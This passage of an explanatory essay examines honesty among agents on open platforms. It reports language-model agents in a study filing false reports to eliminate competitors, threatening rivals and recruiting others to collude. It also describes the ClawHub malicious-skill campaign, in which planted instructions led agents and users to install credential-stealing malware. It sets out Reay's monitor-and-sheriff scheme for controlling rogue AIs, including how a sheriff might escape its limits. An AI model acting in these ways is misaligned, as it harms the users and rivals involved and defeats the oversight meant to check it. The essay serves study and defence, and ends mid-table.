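# Honesty Between Agents on Open Platforms: Policing, Reputation and Stakes

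## Why honesty is a security question when anyone can add an agent

An open agent platform lets outsiders register software agents of their own design to deal with the agents already there. Each agent acts for a principal, the person or organisation for whom it searches, negotiates, writes code or spends money. Researchers were planning such platforms for electronic trade around 2000, and the idea has come back with agents that run on large language models.

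An agent on an open platform knows little about the others beyond what they tell it. If what they tell it is false, it may pay for work that nobody did, or pass its principal's passwords to a thief. Honesty is therefore as much a part of the platform's security as passwords and encryption. An honest agent here means one that does not deceive other agents about its identity, its abilities, its work or its experience of third parties, though it can still be wrong. The main proposals for keeping agents honest are an enforcer that can shut agents down, a record of each agent's past conduct, and a deposit that a dishonest agent loses.

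### Malicious skills on ClawHub

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that runs on its owner's machine, where it can read files, run commands and send messages. Peter Steinberger launched it in 2025 under the name Clawdbot, and it went viral early in 2026. Owners extend it with skills, small packages of mostly written instructions that the agent follows when a task calls for them. Most users get their skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace.

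Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the security company Koi, worked with his own OpenClaw agent to check all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. They found 341 malicious ones, about 12% of the total (Koi, 2026). Koi traced 335 of these to what appeared to be a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

The skills posed as tools people wanted. Koi's list has 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities, 34 bots for the prediction market Polymarket, 28 automatic updaters and 17 connectors for Gmail and other Google services. Another 29 had names very similar to that of ClawHub's own software. The documentation looked professional and said the skill would work only after the reader installed a supporting program, which was the malware. On Apple computers it was Atomic Stealer, which its makers rent out for $500 to $1,000 a month. It collects saved passwords, browser data, login keys for other machines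 and the contents of more than sixty kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. By mid-February Koi had also found malicious skills that posed as security scanners.

Very little of this depended on clever code. *From Automation to Infection* (2026), a blog post from the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, describes a skill named "Yahoo Finance". The package contained almost no real code, and no antivirus engine flagged it. The skill relied on a false statement about what the user had to install.

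Counts of the malicious skills vary widely. The researcher Paul McCarty found 386, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw*. Koi raised its figure to 824 on 16 February, by which time ClawHub had more than 10,700 skills. The security company Antiy counted at least 1,184 in *ClawHavoc*. Researchers checked on different days, while the marketplace was growing fast and deleting listings, and they did not all count the same thing. *Technical Report* (2026), which covers a scan of ClawHub, confirms only 76 cases by hand and counts a copy under a new author as a separate case.

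Studies differ on the number of malicious skills, but they more consistently find that a few accounts published most of them. *MalSkillBench* (2026) gathers 703 malicious skills from public ClawHub repositories, 569 of which came from two accounts. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that Antiy attributed its 1,184 malicious skills to twelve publisher accounts, one of which had contributed 677. The campaign took little effort, the paper explains, because publishing required one file of instructions and an account more than a week old, so the attacker spent only the time needed to prepare each package.

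A skill is in the same position as an outsider's agent on an open platform, because a stranger wrote it, the platform listed it, and somebody else's agent acts on what it claims. Unlike an agent, a skill doesn't bargain or hold its own account. An agent that can also answer questions has more ways to mislead than a skill does.

### Closed and open systems

In a closed system, one designer writes every agent, as when a company runs its own warehouse robots. If a robot reports the wrong position, that is a bug, and the company's engineers fix the code. No robot gains by misleading another, because they all serve the same owner.

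Agents in an open system differ in code, goals and owner. The platform's operator can publish rules for how agents should talk to one another, but it cannot read or edit their programs, and an agent's owner may profit when the agent breaks the rules. Chrysanthos Dellarocas and Mark Klein addressed this problem around 2000 in *Civil Agent Societies*, which dealt with marketplaces where software agents would trade with one another. They argued that the designer of an open marketplace has to expect some agents to break the rules, whether through bad programming or bad intent. They proposed that the marketplace itself supply institutions that detect violations and deal with them, as human societies do, instead of leaving every agent to defend itself.

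The standards of the time did not go that far. FIPA, which wrote specifications for agent platforms, gave each platform a directory where agents advertised their services. Kagal, Finin and Joshi, in *Developing Secure Agent Systems Using Delegation Based Trust Management*, report Poslad and colleagues' criticism of this directory. FIPA had not specified how the directory should handle registrations, so a malicious agent could advertise a service that did not exist or misrepresent a real one. FIPA also gave the platform a management service that issued orders to agents, but agents did not have to obey them. In January 2026, ClawHub had much the same weakness as the FIPA directory.

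### What authentication leaves open

The usual first answer is authentication, which makes every agent prove who it is. An agent signs its messages with a secret key, and anyone can check that the signature came from the holder of that key. A valid signature proves who made a claim, but not that the claim is true. Kagal and colleagues point out that in a closed environment, agents deal with familiar partners whose rights and credibility they already know, so identifying a partner tells them nearly everything they need. In an open environment, agents have to do business with strangers, and the paper says their true identities can be "un-informative".

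In June 2026, ClawHub's records named the publisher of almost every skill on the marketplace but held next to no evidence of whether the skill did what its description promised. Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, collected all 65,175 listings that month. An owner's name appeared on 99.82% of them, but 77.86% had neither a star nor a comment. About 85% of the skills whose text the researchers could analyse contained wording that pointed to a sensitive power, such as running commands or reaching the network.

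ClawHub arguably never had real authentication. A week-old account proves very little, and *Towards Secure Agent Skills* concludes that nobody could have told the twelve ClawHavoc accounts from honest newcomers in advance. The technologist Bouzoukas (2026), in *If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties*, wants marketplaces to verify every publisher, but he regards this as one duty among several. Identity frameworks help establish who acted and who authorised the action, and he also wants marketplaces to record what ran, what access it had, what it changed and when it stopped.

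Kagal and colleagues proposed that agents present credentials rather than just a name. Credentials are signed statements by others about an agent's properties, such as membership of an organisation, a recommendation or a permission delegated by another agent. The agent receiving them would check them against its own policy to decide whether to serve or believe the stranger. This helps, but the receiving agent must then decide whether to trust the signer, who may also be a stranger. Credentials also describe the past, so they can miss later changes. In August 2026 TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* covered research by Zenity Labs into attackers who had cloned AI skills and added the malicious code only later, so a check on the day of registration would have found nothing wrong. One family of these skills had reached 1.7 million downloads.

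Authentication is still useful, because a record of past conduct and a deposit must both be tied to an identity that lasts from one deal to the next.

### What agents lie about, and why

An agent can misrepresent its identity. The simplest way is impersonation, as with the ClawHub skills that copied the look of better-known ones. More subtly, one party can run many identities, which security researchers call Sybil identities, and present them as independent. In re-entry, often called whitewashing, a party abandons an identity with a bad record and returns under a new one. *Technical Report* describes this on ClawHub, where the same malicious skill came back under new identifiers or new authors.

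Abilities are easy to misstate too. The "Yahoo Finance" skill offered financial data but had almost no code for providing it. A buyer can often discover such a lie with a trial task if a failed trial does no damage, but on ClawHub the damage came during setup.

Lies about finished work are harder to catch, because checking work may take nearly as much effort as doing it. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a skill presented as a way to compare brokers, banks, cryptocurrency exchanges and money-transfer services. Its instructions required the agent to send users through the publisher's referral links, which earned the publisher a commission, and the publisher could change the list of recommended products at any time after installation. The user received what looked like an expert comparison, and nothing in it revealed that the publisher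 had picked the products.

False reports can also corrupt what agents learn from one another's experience. A buyer who cannot judge a seller directly asks those who have dealt with it before, so false testimony damages the remedy people turn to when other checks fail. The ClawHavoc attackers inflated ratings and download counts until their skills appeared above the legitimate ones. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security tester, had demonstrated this weakness by building a skill with a harmless backdoor and inflating its popularity, and many users downloaded it. Sybil identities make such testimony easy to fake, since one party can write all the reviews.

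False statements come from malice, self-interest or error, and the reason matters as much as the subject. ClawHavoc was malicious, and the people behind it wanted access to other people's machines and money. Self-interest is milder and probably more common on a mature platform. The financial skill stole no passwords, but its publisher earned more when its advice leaned one way. As for error, VirusTotal separated the intentionally malicious skills in its sample from a large group that were dangerous only because their developers had written them carelessly, with excessive permissions or passwords left in the code.

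An outsider often cannot tell an honest error from a lie. Xiong and Zhang compared three of the scanners that inspect ClawHub on the 61,990 skills that all three had covered. On 23,702 of those skills, at least one scanner raised a flag while another did not. The scanners look at different features and apply different rules, and none had any evident reason to deceive. A platform that punished every false report would punish many honest reporters, and some of them would stop reporting.

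### How dishonest sellers drive out honest ones

Dishonesty also harms agents that nobody has cheated. George Akerlof explained the mechanism in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using the example of used cars, where a lemon is a bad car that looks like a good one. The same mechanism applies to any market in which sellers know the quality of what they sell and buyers do not.

Suppose agents sell research reports. An honest report is worth 100 to the buyer and costs 70 to produce. A dishonest agent sends a worthless report that costs it nothing. If half the sellers are honest, the average report is worth 50, so a sensible buyer will pay no more than 50. That doesn't cover an honest agent's costs, so honest agents leave. The average quality falls, buyers offer less, and eventually only worthless reports are for sale. Honest agents can stay in the market only if they make up at least 70% of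 sellers, because the average report is then worth at least 70. Any buyer would gladly pay an honest agent 80, and the agent would gladly accept, but they don't trade because the agent can't prove it is honest.

ClawHub has not visibly followed this pattern. Xiong and Zhang estimate that it had 33,399 listings in March 2026, after the reports of malware, and the number nearly doubled by June. New listings did fall steeply after March, but nothing in the study links the drop to distrust. One likely reason the market kept growing is that people who don't know the risk keep installing skills, and they bear the losses themselves. Akerlof's buyers, by contrast, know how bad the average seller is and lower their offers accordingly. The pressure on honest sellers is easier to see in OpenClaw's advice that users start with publishers they already trust. This advice is sensible for users, but it puts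 honest newcomers at a disadvantage because of what dishonest newcomers have done.

### When cheating pays

An inequality helps compare the designs. It is a simplified version of Gary Becker's 1968 economic account of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain against the expected punishment.

Let G be what an agent gains by cheating, and p the chance that the platform or another agent catches it. S is its stake: money or tokens that it has deposited and can lose if someone shows that it broke the rules. V is the value of the future business it would lose along with its good name. The cheat keeps G either way. Then cheating fails to pay when

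p(S + V) > G.

Suppose an agent can gain 100 by cheating, has an even chance of being caught (p = 0.5), and would lose future business worth 150 if caught. With no stake, its expected loss is 0.5 × 150 = 75, so cheating gains it 25 on average. With a stake of 60 that it also forfeits if caught, the expected loss is 0.5 × (60 + 150) = 105, so cheating loses it 5 on average. Cheating breaks even at a stake of 50.

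The result is sensitive to every term. If the chance of detection drops from 0.5 to 0.4, the stake of 60 no longer suffices, because the expected loss is only 84. If the agent has no future business to lose, the stake has to exceed 200. G must also include everything the agent can take before anyone stops it. If it cheats ten customers for 100 each under one identity, it gains 1,000, and losing 210 would not deter it even if detection were certain. This is a practical concern, since a single ClawHub account had 677 malicious skills.

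The result also depends on the assumption that the cheat keeps its gain. Escrow can prevent this when the gain is a payment, but not when it is a stolen password. In escrow, a third party holds the payment until the buyer accepts the work, so a cheat whom the buyer catches in time never receives G. In the example, the agent then has an even chance of gaining 100 or losing 150, so cheating loses on average even with no stake.

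For a ClawHavoc publisher in January 2026, the left side of the inequality was close to zero. S was zero because ClawHub required no deposit, and V was little more because the account was new and took only a week to replace. The attackers may have paid rent for their malware, but they owed that money whether or not anyone caught them, so it did not deter them.

OpenClaw first tried to improve detection. It had VirusTotal scan every skill on publication, block those it judged malicious and rescan active ones daily, while warning users that this was "not a silver bullet". Between February and May 2026, Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that nobody had blocked, including the one with the commissions. Xiong and Zhang compared the scanners with human judgement. Two annotators with software security experience reviewed 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results, then settled their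 disagreements. The best scanner had flagged about 61% of the skills they thought deserved a closer look, and the worst about 22%. These figures are at most rough guides to p, because the sample came from a pool of only 276 skills and "deserves a closer look" is a broader category than "malicious".

Better detection protects users, because a skill that ClawHub blocks before anyone installs it earns its publisher nothing. But it barely deters attackers who have almost nothing to lose. OpenClaw banned the accounts that Unit 42 reported, and each of those publishers lost an account. When S and V are both near zero, raising p from 0.2 to 0.6 triples the expected penalty but leaves it near zero, so the attacker has little reason not to try again.

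Each family of designs works mainly on one of these terms. An enforcer, or sheriff, is a program or agent with authority to investigate other agents and to stop or remove them. Its investigations raise p, and removal ends the offender's future business under that identity. Reputation systems, which build a record of an agent's conduct from the reports of others, try to raise V by making a good record worth more than a single act of cheating. One system now in use is ERC-8004, a standard for registering agents and collecting feedback on them. Stakes raise S directly, and the platform punishes offenders by slashing, or taking part or all of their deposit. The terms also depend on one another, since a stake does not deter cheating when p is zero, and V shrinks when a new identity costs almost nothing.

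The condition assumes that the agent responds to incentives, or at least that its principal does and controls the agent. A careless agent does not weigh p against G before it makes a mistake, though a penalty may persuade its owner to test it better. An attacker who wants to do damage rather than make a profit may value G more highly than any practical stake could match. An agent may also not be acting for its principal at all. Unit 42 observes that a malicious skill can act through the agent's own authenticated sessions. Even if the agent's owner has years of good conduct and a large deposit at stake, the person who wrote the skill has no reason to protect either, because both belong to the owner.

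## A sheriff with the power to shut agents down

An enforcer with the power to shut agents down can stop even those that no penalty would deter.

Douglas Reay designed an enforcer of this kind in a series of eight posts on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. He published them between 14 March and 16 April 2018, but some of the text is probably older, since one post describes the internet of 2013.

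Reay had more dangerous agents in mind than dishonest traders. He imagined several AIs at large on the internet, each able to make itself more capable by rewriting its own code. They have agreed to do this more slowly than they could, because an AI that raced ahead could overpower the others. When one breaks the agreement, the rest form a posse to stop the rogue. If the posse stops rogues reliably, no AI gains by breaking its promises, so even AIs with quite different goals can trust them. The promise concerns self-improvement rather than goods for sale, but like traders on an open platform, the AIs need a reason to believe strangers.

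### How reliable the posse has to be

*Defect or Cooperate*, the third post, works out when an AI would keep such an agreement out of self-interest. In its example, ten AIs each control a tenth of the available computers, and one of them, Clippy, cares only about making paperclips. Clippy can try to seize everything and end up with either everything or nothing, or it can cooperate and keep its tenth unless another AI succeeds in seizing everything.

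Let f be the chance that a grab succeeds and c the chance that cooperation lasts. A grab is worth f to Clippy and cooperation is worth c/10, so Clippy cooperates when c is more than ten times f. In Reay's examples, c is the chance that the posse defeats a rogue, or 1 − f. If the posse wins 99% of the time, cooperation is worth 0.099 and a grab 0.01. At 90%, cooperation is worth 0.09 and a grab 0.1, so Clippy does slightly better by attacking. At 50%, every AI whose values allowed it would attack immediately. Clippy breaks even when the posse's chance of winning is 10/11, or about 91%.

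By the same arithmetic, a larger posse must be even more reliable. With twenty equal members, each has a twentieth to lose, and the break-even point rises to 20/21, about 95%. The posse needs these odds even though a defeated rogue loses whatever it grabbed, whereas the deterrence condition lets a cheat keep its gain. Reay notes that he assumes completely conflicting goals, and that AIs with some shared aims would gain more from cooperating. But an AI that overrates its chances will attack even a posse that is reliable enough.

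### Gateway, Watcher, Monitor and Sheriff

Reay did not think any posse could reach such odds on the ordinary internet. *Environments for killing AIs* explains that a hunted AI could leave encrypted copies of itself on poorly guarded machines all over the world, and that finding one copy would not reveal the rest. Detecting a rogue would be harder still, because a less capable observer may be unable to follow deliberately obscured code. Reay proposed changing the environment in which AIs run. *Trustworthy Computing*, the sixth post, divides the work among four kinds of program.

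The Gateway decides which programs may run on a transparent pool of computers that Reay calls GlassNet. It hands out access keys that expire, following rules that the posse and humanity have agreed on. Reay wants the Gateway to be purely mechanical, because it only applies a contract and needs no great ability to do so.

The Watcher looks for AI activity on all other computers, which Reay calls FogNet. It doesn't have to follow every phone, because a rogue needs machines with storage and good connections as well as processing power. Reay estimates there are about a million of these, counting each office or campus network as one. If the networks rented out their idle computing power, they would have a central way to notice when some of it unexpectedly went missing. The Watcher is a full AI with an open-ended task, so it works under a Monitor like any other member. The other members would keep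 it capable by donating old pieces of their own code, rather than having it improve itself. The posse could run several Watchers built from different donations.

Each Monitor reads the code and data of a single AI to check that the AI keeps to the standards it has agreed to. Reay also considered watching an AI's message traffic from outside, or looking for abilities it was not supposed to have, but he thought reading its code and data directly was the most powerful method. This method works only if the AI cooperates, so he puts the burden of proof on the AI. The posse treats every AI as a rogue unless it keeps itself understandable to its Monitor. The AI has to write clear code, change that code no faster than the Monitor can assess it, and send no more messages than the Monitor can read.

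A Sheriff starts work when the Watcher finds signs of a new AI or a Monitor reports that a member has stopped complying. The Gateway then shifts computing resources to the Sheriff, which investigates, proposes a solution, waits for the posse to confirm it and carries it out. By "kill", Reay means anything that stops the rogue from being a threat. The Sheriff might cut off the rogue's computers, delete its backups or alter its code. It might also gain the ability to do these things and make the rogue surrender by threatening to use it.

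A reader of *Environments for killing AIs* doubted that any of this would work, and asked why cutting off a rogue's access would kill it if it can survive in as many hiding places as Reay describes. The post partly answers this by saying that the posse doesn't have to find every copy if it can keep the rogue so short of computing power that it improves more slowly than the posse does. But the posse then has to stay on guard for as long as a copy might survive. Under *Defect or Cooperate*, Reay asked a sceptical reader to judge the finished series, and the reader still wanted a clearer picture of how anyone would kill an AI.

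The scheme also needs the AIs to be roughly equal. Reay assumes a posse of twenty, close enough in ability that extra resources would let a Sheriff match or overtake any one of them. He concedes that a rogue might stumble on a discovery that made it a thousand times more efficient. Even if the posse's members then lent the Sheriff 90% of their resources, they could not count on winning unless the Gateway controlled all of the rogue's computers, or at least some essential ones.

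### How a newcomer joins

Suppose a new AI is running on FogNet and wants to become a member. *Trustworthy Computing* sets out the procedure:

1. The posse and the newcomer agree on the code of a new Monitor, which all of them can read. Its task is limited to a set amount of computing over a set number of days.
2. The newcomer and every existing member send the Gateway a signed message consenting to that allowance. The message includes a hash of the Monitor's code, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code.
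3. The Gateway launches the Monitor, which creates its own keys for signing messages and tells the newcomer that it is ready.
4. The newcomer writes a transparent version of itself that meets the posse's standards, and gives the Monitor a key for reading it.
5. If the Monitor finds that this version complies, it signals the Gateway, which launches the version on GlassNet.
6. Shortly before the Monitor's time runs out, a more capable Monitor takes over, again for a limited period.

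The last step extends a single inspection into a continuous record, so each member can show that it complied when it joined and has never since changed itself in a way its Monitor could not understand. ClawHub had nothing comparable when attackers added malicious code to skills that had been harmless when they were registered. The procedure is less thorough with the newcomer's old copy, which is still running on FogNet when the new one starts. If the old copy keeps improving itself in secret, the Watcher has to catch it.

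The newcomer also takes a risk, because GlassNet could be a trap that the founding members built to lure in inexperienced AIs. Reay (2018) proposed in *Believable Promises* that the founders counter this suspicion with evidence that would be prohibitively hard to fake. They could film people at several sites starting the system from published code, allow random inspections, and spread copies of the record so widely that nobody could alter them all. An AI also has reason to worry that rivals might learn enough from its Monitor to simulate it. They could then exploit it, much as a company that could predict a competitor's sealed bids could beat each bid by a dollar. Reay therefore wants each Monitor to run across many machines in places that the other AIs can't identify.

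A Sheriff may also bargain with a rogue, for instance by promising it resources for joining the posse. The rogue has to estimate what the promise will be worth once the posse has made similar deals with others. Reay considers a promise of 5X/N, where X is an amount of resources and N is the final number of rogues with deals. If the posse expects five deals, the rogue can expect X. But if someone creates five more rogues, known as Sybil identities, just to collect rewards, N rises to ten and the first rogue gets half of X. Reay would have Monitors check that no posse member was creating Sybils, and would reward a group of nearly identical rogues less than the same number of different ones.

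### Ending the sheriff

The Sheriff must terminate the rogue and then itself. Reay says the hardest problem is creating a Sheriff that the posse can trust to terminate itself. A rogue improves itself as fast as it can, so the posse must let the Sheriff improve itself even faster. By the time the Sheriff is ahead, its code may be too complex for any member or Monitor to understand, let alone check as it runs. Reay fears that a Sheriff this capable could get around the expiry of its keys from the Gateway by persuading humanity to give it all of GlassNet's resources directly. It could then kill the other AIs along with the rogue.

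An invented example, which does not come from Reay's posts, gives an idea of the scale. The rogue starts out 1.5 times as able as the Sheriff. Its ability grows by 5% a day, while the Sheriff, with more computers, grows by 10%. The Sheriff draws level after t days, where

(1.10 / 1.05)^t = 1.5,

which gives t ≈ 8.7. It therefore overtakes the rogue in about nine days, by which time it is about 2.3 times as able as it was at the start. Suppose the posse's Monitors can follow a program up to 1.5 times the Sheriff's starting ability. They lose track of the Sheriff after a little over four days, while it is still behind the rogue.

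More computers would shorten the chase but not remove the difficulty. If the Sheriff grew by 20% a day, it would catch up in about three days, at roughly 1.7 times its starting ability. However fast it grows, it has to pass 1.5 times its starting ability, because the rogue began there. So if the rogue was already too capable for the Monitors to follow, any Sheriff that overtakes it will be too. The posse can avoid this only by winning another way, such as cutting off computers the rogue depends on.

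Reay argues that such a Sheriff would still be easier to build than a fully trustworthy AI that people could safely put in charge of the world. His first reason is that a short task leaves less time for a program's understanding of its values to drift from what its designers intended. Suppose the Sheriff discovers how to blow up the Earth, and this is the surest way to get rid of the rogue for good. Although the posse may never have thought to forbid it, the Sheriff could easily work out that they would object. An AI in permanent charge of humanity would face much harder questions, such as whether people would choose, after thousands of years of change, to give up their bodies and live as programs.

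The short task removes one danger. Reay's Sheriff goes after a single existing rogue, whereas a permanent hunter might try to alter humanity, or the way computers work, so that no new rogues could appear. But the Earth example leaves out the possibility that the Sheriff knows what the posse would want and no longer cares. Time may also be the wrong measure of drift. In the invented example, the Sheriff more than doubles its ability in nine days, and its goals could change with each rewrite, so it might drift more than a program that ran unaltered for ten years.

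It is also unclear when the Sheriff's task is over. If a rogue can hide copies of itself as well as Reay says, the Sheriff can never be certain that it has gone. Reay sensibly proposes that the Sheriff stop once the remaining risk no longer justifies further efforts to reduce it. But the Sheriff would make that judgement itself, at a point when nobody else could follow its reasoning.

His second reason is that the Sheriff only has to be good enough for one job. This builds on *The advantage of not being open-ended*, the fifth post in the series, which recommends giving a program a fixed budget and a clear test of when it has finished. Reay's example is a program whose task is to improve a chess program. Without a limit, it might improve itself first, and nobody could predict when it would stop. Reay would allow it a total of ten million processor cycles for improving itself and the chess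 program. It would have to propose how to divide them and wait for approval before starting.

A reader objected that limiting resources is not enough if the goal has no limit. A chess program can always get better, so the AI still has a reason to look for ways around its budget, such as building a successor on another computer or persuading people to change their minds. The reader wanted goals that need only limited resources to achieve. Reay's general rule meets this objection because it calls for a sufficiently good solution rather than the best possible one, but his chess example is still open to it because the program's goal there is the strongest result it can get within the budget.

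A Sheriff's goal has an end, but its budget has no fixed limit, because the ability it needs depends on the rogue. If the rogue speeds up, the posse has to increase the budget or let the Sheriff lose, and each increase takes the Sheriff's ability further beyond that of its Monitors. Reay does not claim to have made the Sheriff safe. He presents it as humanity's "Plan B" in case someone launches an unsupervised AI before a better design is ready, and his two reasons are strong enough to support that.

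### Who checks the enforcer

In *Environments for killing AIs*, Reay asks who will guard the guards. A Monitor that can understand a very capable AI must be very capable itself, and it holds that AI's secrets. He therefore divides the power. The Gateway controls the computers but makes no judgements. A Monitor judges one AI for a limited time, using code that every member has read. The Watcher has a Monitor of its own, and the Sheriff needs the posse's consent before it acts.

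A later reader of *Trustworthy Computing* thought that this internal enforcement "may still be vulnerable to corrupting influence", though less fragile than relying purely on an AI's goals. The reader didn't explain how the corruption would happen, but some ways are obvious. Requiring the posse's consent gives little protection if the members vote on evidence that only the Sheriff has seen. A corrupted Monitor could clear a rogue or accuse an honest member. Replacing Monitors regularly would limit how long a corrupted one could do damage, and several Watchers with different code would be harder to corrupt than one.

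The Gateway has no such backup in Reay's description, and anyone who captured it would decide which AIs could run. The first post of the series, *Optimum number of single points of failure*, advises designers to minimise the number of parts whose failure alone would bring down the whole system, but accepts that some are impractical to remove. The Gateway looks like one of these. Its simplicity makes it easier to inspect, which is probably the best protection available.

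The division of roles also doesn't help if most of the posse becomes dishonest. The members write the Monitors and approve the Sheriff's plans, so a dishonest majority could declare an honest AI a rogue. A comment on another LessWrong post, *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs*, predicts that AIs partly aligned with humanity would form a coalition, and that misaligned ones might form another in response. Reay's four programs would work equally well for either coalition. He does give people some influence, since they help set the Gateway's rules and could adjust each AI's resources on the advice of the other AIs, but this is a check only while people can tell good advice from bad.

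Recent work outside the forum also raises doubts about enforcers of this kind. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, examines what the United States could do at short notice about a rogue AI that had spread around the world. One option is to send a "hunter/killer AI" after it. Vermeer considers the idea speculative and doubts it would work against a sophisticated rogue. He also warns that people could lose control of the hunter, which is the danger that worried Reay.

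### Revoking access on an ordinary platform

An ordinary agent platform does not need most of this machinery. Its operator controls the registry and can revoke an agent's access by closing its account or cancelling its keys, even if the agent is more capable than the operator. The enforcer therefore does not need to improve itself, and the operator can routinely shut it down too by cancelling its permissions.

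Revoking an agent's access does not recover stolen passwords or stop the agent from running elsewhere. Its owner may also return under a new name, as happened on ClawHub, and doing so may take far less effort than hiding copies of a rogue AI.

Someone must still decide who lied. Suppose one agent pays another to verify 500 suppliers' addresses, and 30 of the results are wrong. The seller may have invented them, or it may have checked carefully against an outdated directory. The buyer may also have altered the file to get a refund. The operator can look up the messages and perhaps the delivered file, but these don't show which explanation is true. A Monitor with access to the seller's internals could find out whether the seller ran the checks. Few owners would agree to that, since it would expose their methods and their clients' data to whoever ran the Monitor.

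The operator could borrow Reay's reversed burden of proof and remove any agent that can't show it did the work. That would make lying harder, but it would also shut out honest agents that keep poor records. Even a fairly accurate enforcer can do a lot of harm when dishonest agents are rare. If 40 of a platform's 1,000 agents are dishonest, an enforcer that catches 80% of them and wrongly accuses 5% of the honest agents would shut down 32 dishonest agents and 48 honest ones. In that case, 60% of the agents it removes did nothing wrong.

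Operators also have their own interests. One that earns a commission on every deal may be slow to investigate its busiest seller, and the seller's victims have nobody else to complain to. Reay's separation of powers would help here, and it would be much easier to arrange than among self-improving AIs. One party could investigate and another approve the penalty, with the investigator's authority ending when the case does. The same limits would suit language-model enforcers, which researchers have begun to test. If the platform only suspended agents at first, it could restore the 48 honest ones on appeal. But an honest agent loses business during a suspension long enough for a proper appeal, while a short suspension lets some of the cheats back in.

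## Enforcement tried on language model agents

Researchers have tested simpler enforcers than Reay's on language model agents. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, relied on the agents themselves to detect misconduct, because a separate monitor for every agent is hard to provide when many different owners run agents. Any agent could report another, and the platform could remove the accused. In the simplest version, the dishonest agents used reports to get rid of competitors.

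### Three simulated platforms

On the first platform, each agent advertised a product in short posts. Sixty-four simulated users, played by a small language model, voted for their favourite posts, and an agent's reward was the number of votes it received. On the second, pairs of chatbots answered the same request, and five simulated users chose the better answer. On the third, agents fished in a shared lake that began with 3,000 fish. An agent's reward was its catch, but if the agents took too many fish, the stock collapsed and no agent earned anything more.

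Ye and Steinhardt adapted the rules from Meta's advertising policies, OpenAI's usage policies and a United Nations code for responsible fishing. Some of the rules, such as those against hateful content and overfishing, have little to do with honesty. Others forbid deceptive product claims, impersonation and false statements about catches.

Each run lasted 15 rounds, with 16 to 64 agents on the first two platforms and 4 to 20 on the lake. In every round, an agent could report others by naming them and giving a reason. An agent that the platform removed earned nothing for the rest of the run.

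Half the agents in each run were bad actors, which Ye and Steinhardt created in two ways. In some runs, they trained copies of the open model Qwen3-Next on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code, unrelated to advertising, chatbots or fishing. Earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave much more broadly. The good agents in these runs had the same amount of extra training, on good advice and secure code. In other runs, the bad agents had no extra training, only aggressive instructions. Ye and Steinhardt used three sets, in which they told the agents to win at all costs, hinted that they could use the rules to eliminate rivals, or told them outright to do so with false reports.

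A stronger model, GPT-5-mini, read each agent's actions and written reasoning to decide who had actually broken the rules. A more expensive judge agreed with it on 81% to 89% of agents, depending on the platform. GPT-5-mini missed between a fifth and a quarter of the violators that the more expensive judge found, so some of the reports that the study counts as false were probably true.

### False reports as a weapon

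In the simplest version, which Ye and Steinhardt call Naive, a single report removed the reported agent at once. The bad agents with the unrelated training broke the rules more often than the good ones. On the advertising and chatbot platforms, a much larger share of their reports were also false. As a result, these two platforms removed agents that followed the rules nearly as fast as agents that broke them.

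Nobody had trained or told these agents to misuse reports. Some explained the tactic in their reasoning, and one wrote that it was reporting a direct competitor because "it's always good to eliminate competition". A few also threatened rivals in private messages or tried to recruit other agents to report a third agent.

On the lake, the same agents filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that a seller gains from the removal of any rival, honest or not, whereas a fisher gains most from removing greedy fishers that deplete the stock. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because removing a restrained fisher also leaves more fish for everyone else. But agents with aggressive instructions filed so many false reports on the lake that most of the agents had been removed within three rounds, before overfishing could become a problem.

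The chatbot platform's instructions may have encouraged false reports, because the same sentence reminded every agent to think about its place on the leaderboard and about whether its last opponent deserved a report. But the good agents received the same reminder and filed far fewer false reports, and the advertising platform had no such reminder. The pattern also appeared with a second model, GPT-OSS-120B. Doubling the bad training data from 10,000 to 20,000 examples produced more false reports, while adding competitors made no clear difference.

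The Naive platform did not meet the deterrence condition. A false accuser could gain a share of its rival's business and risked nothing, so even a small gain made lying worthwhile.

### Making false reports costly

Ye and Steinhardt then tried four ways of handling the same reports. In Checked, a very small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, reviewed the accused agent's last three rounds and the accuser's stated reason. The platform removed the accused only if this verifier found a clear violation. Unlike one of Reay's Monitors, the verifier had no access to the agent's reasoning. It saw only the agent's actions, which are all that most real platforms could see. Checked filtered out many false reports, but the platform had to pay for every check, and an accuser whose report failed could try again in the next round at no cost.

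Backfire added a penalty that removed any accuser whose report the verifier rejected, whether the accuser had made one honest mistake or lied repeatedly.

RepVote gave each agent a reputation for accurate reporting. If the verifier has upheld v of an agent's reports and rejected f, its reputation is

(2 + v) / (3 + v + f).

A newcomer therefore starts at 2/3. When one agent reports another, the platform adds the accuser's reputation to a running total for the accused, and the verifier checks the accused only when that total reaches 2/3. A newcomer can trigger a check alone, but an agent with a poor record needs further reports to do so.

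An agent can exploit RepVote by filing one false report for every two true ones, because this ratio doesn't reduce its influence. With ten upheld reports and five rejected ones, its reputation is 12/18, the same 2/3 it started with. The last version, EscRepVote, gives each false report more weight than the one before. The first counts as three, the second as six, the third as nine and so on, so five false reports count as 45. The same agent's reputation falls to 12/58, or about 0.21, and it would need 90 upheld reports in total, rather than ten, to get back to 2/3.

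Ye and Steinhardt compared the versions by tracking the share of violators and the share of compliant agents that each one removed over the rounds. Random removal would score 1, and higher is better. The first three columns of scores below are for bad agents with the unrelated training, and the last three are for agents explicitly told to abuse the reports.

| Version | Advertising, trained | Chatbots, trained | Fishing, trained | Advertising, told | Chatbots, told | Fishing, told |
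|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 1.34 | 1.36 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.00 | 6.83 | 2.45 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.63 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
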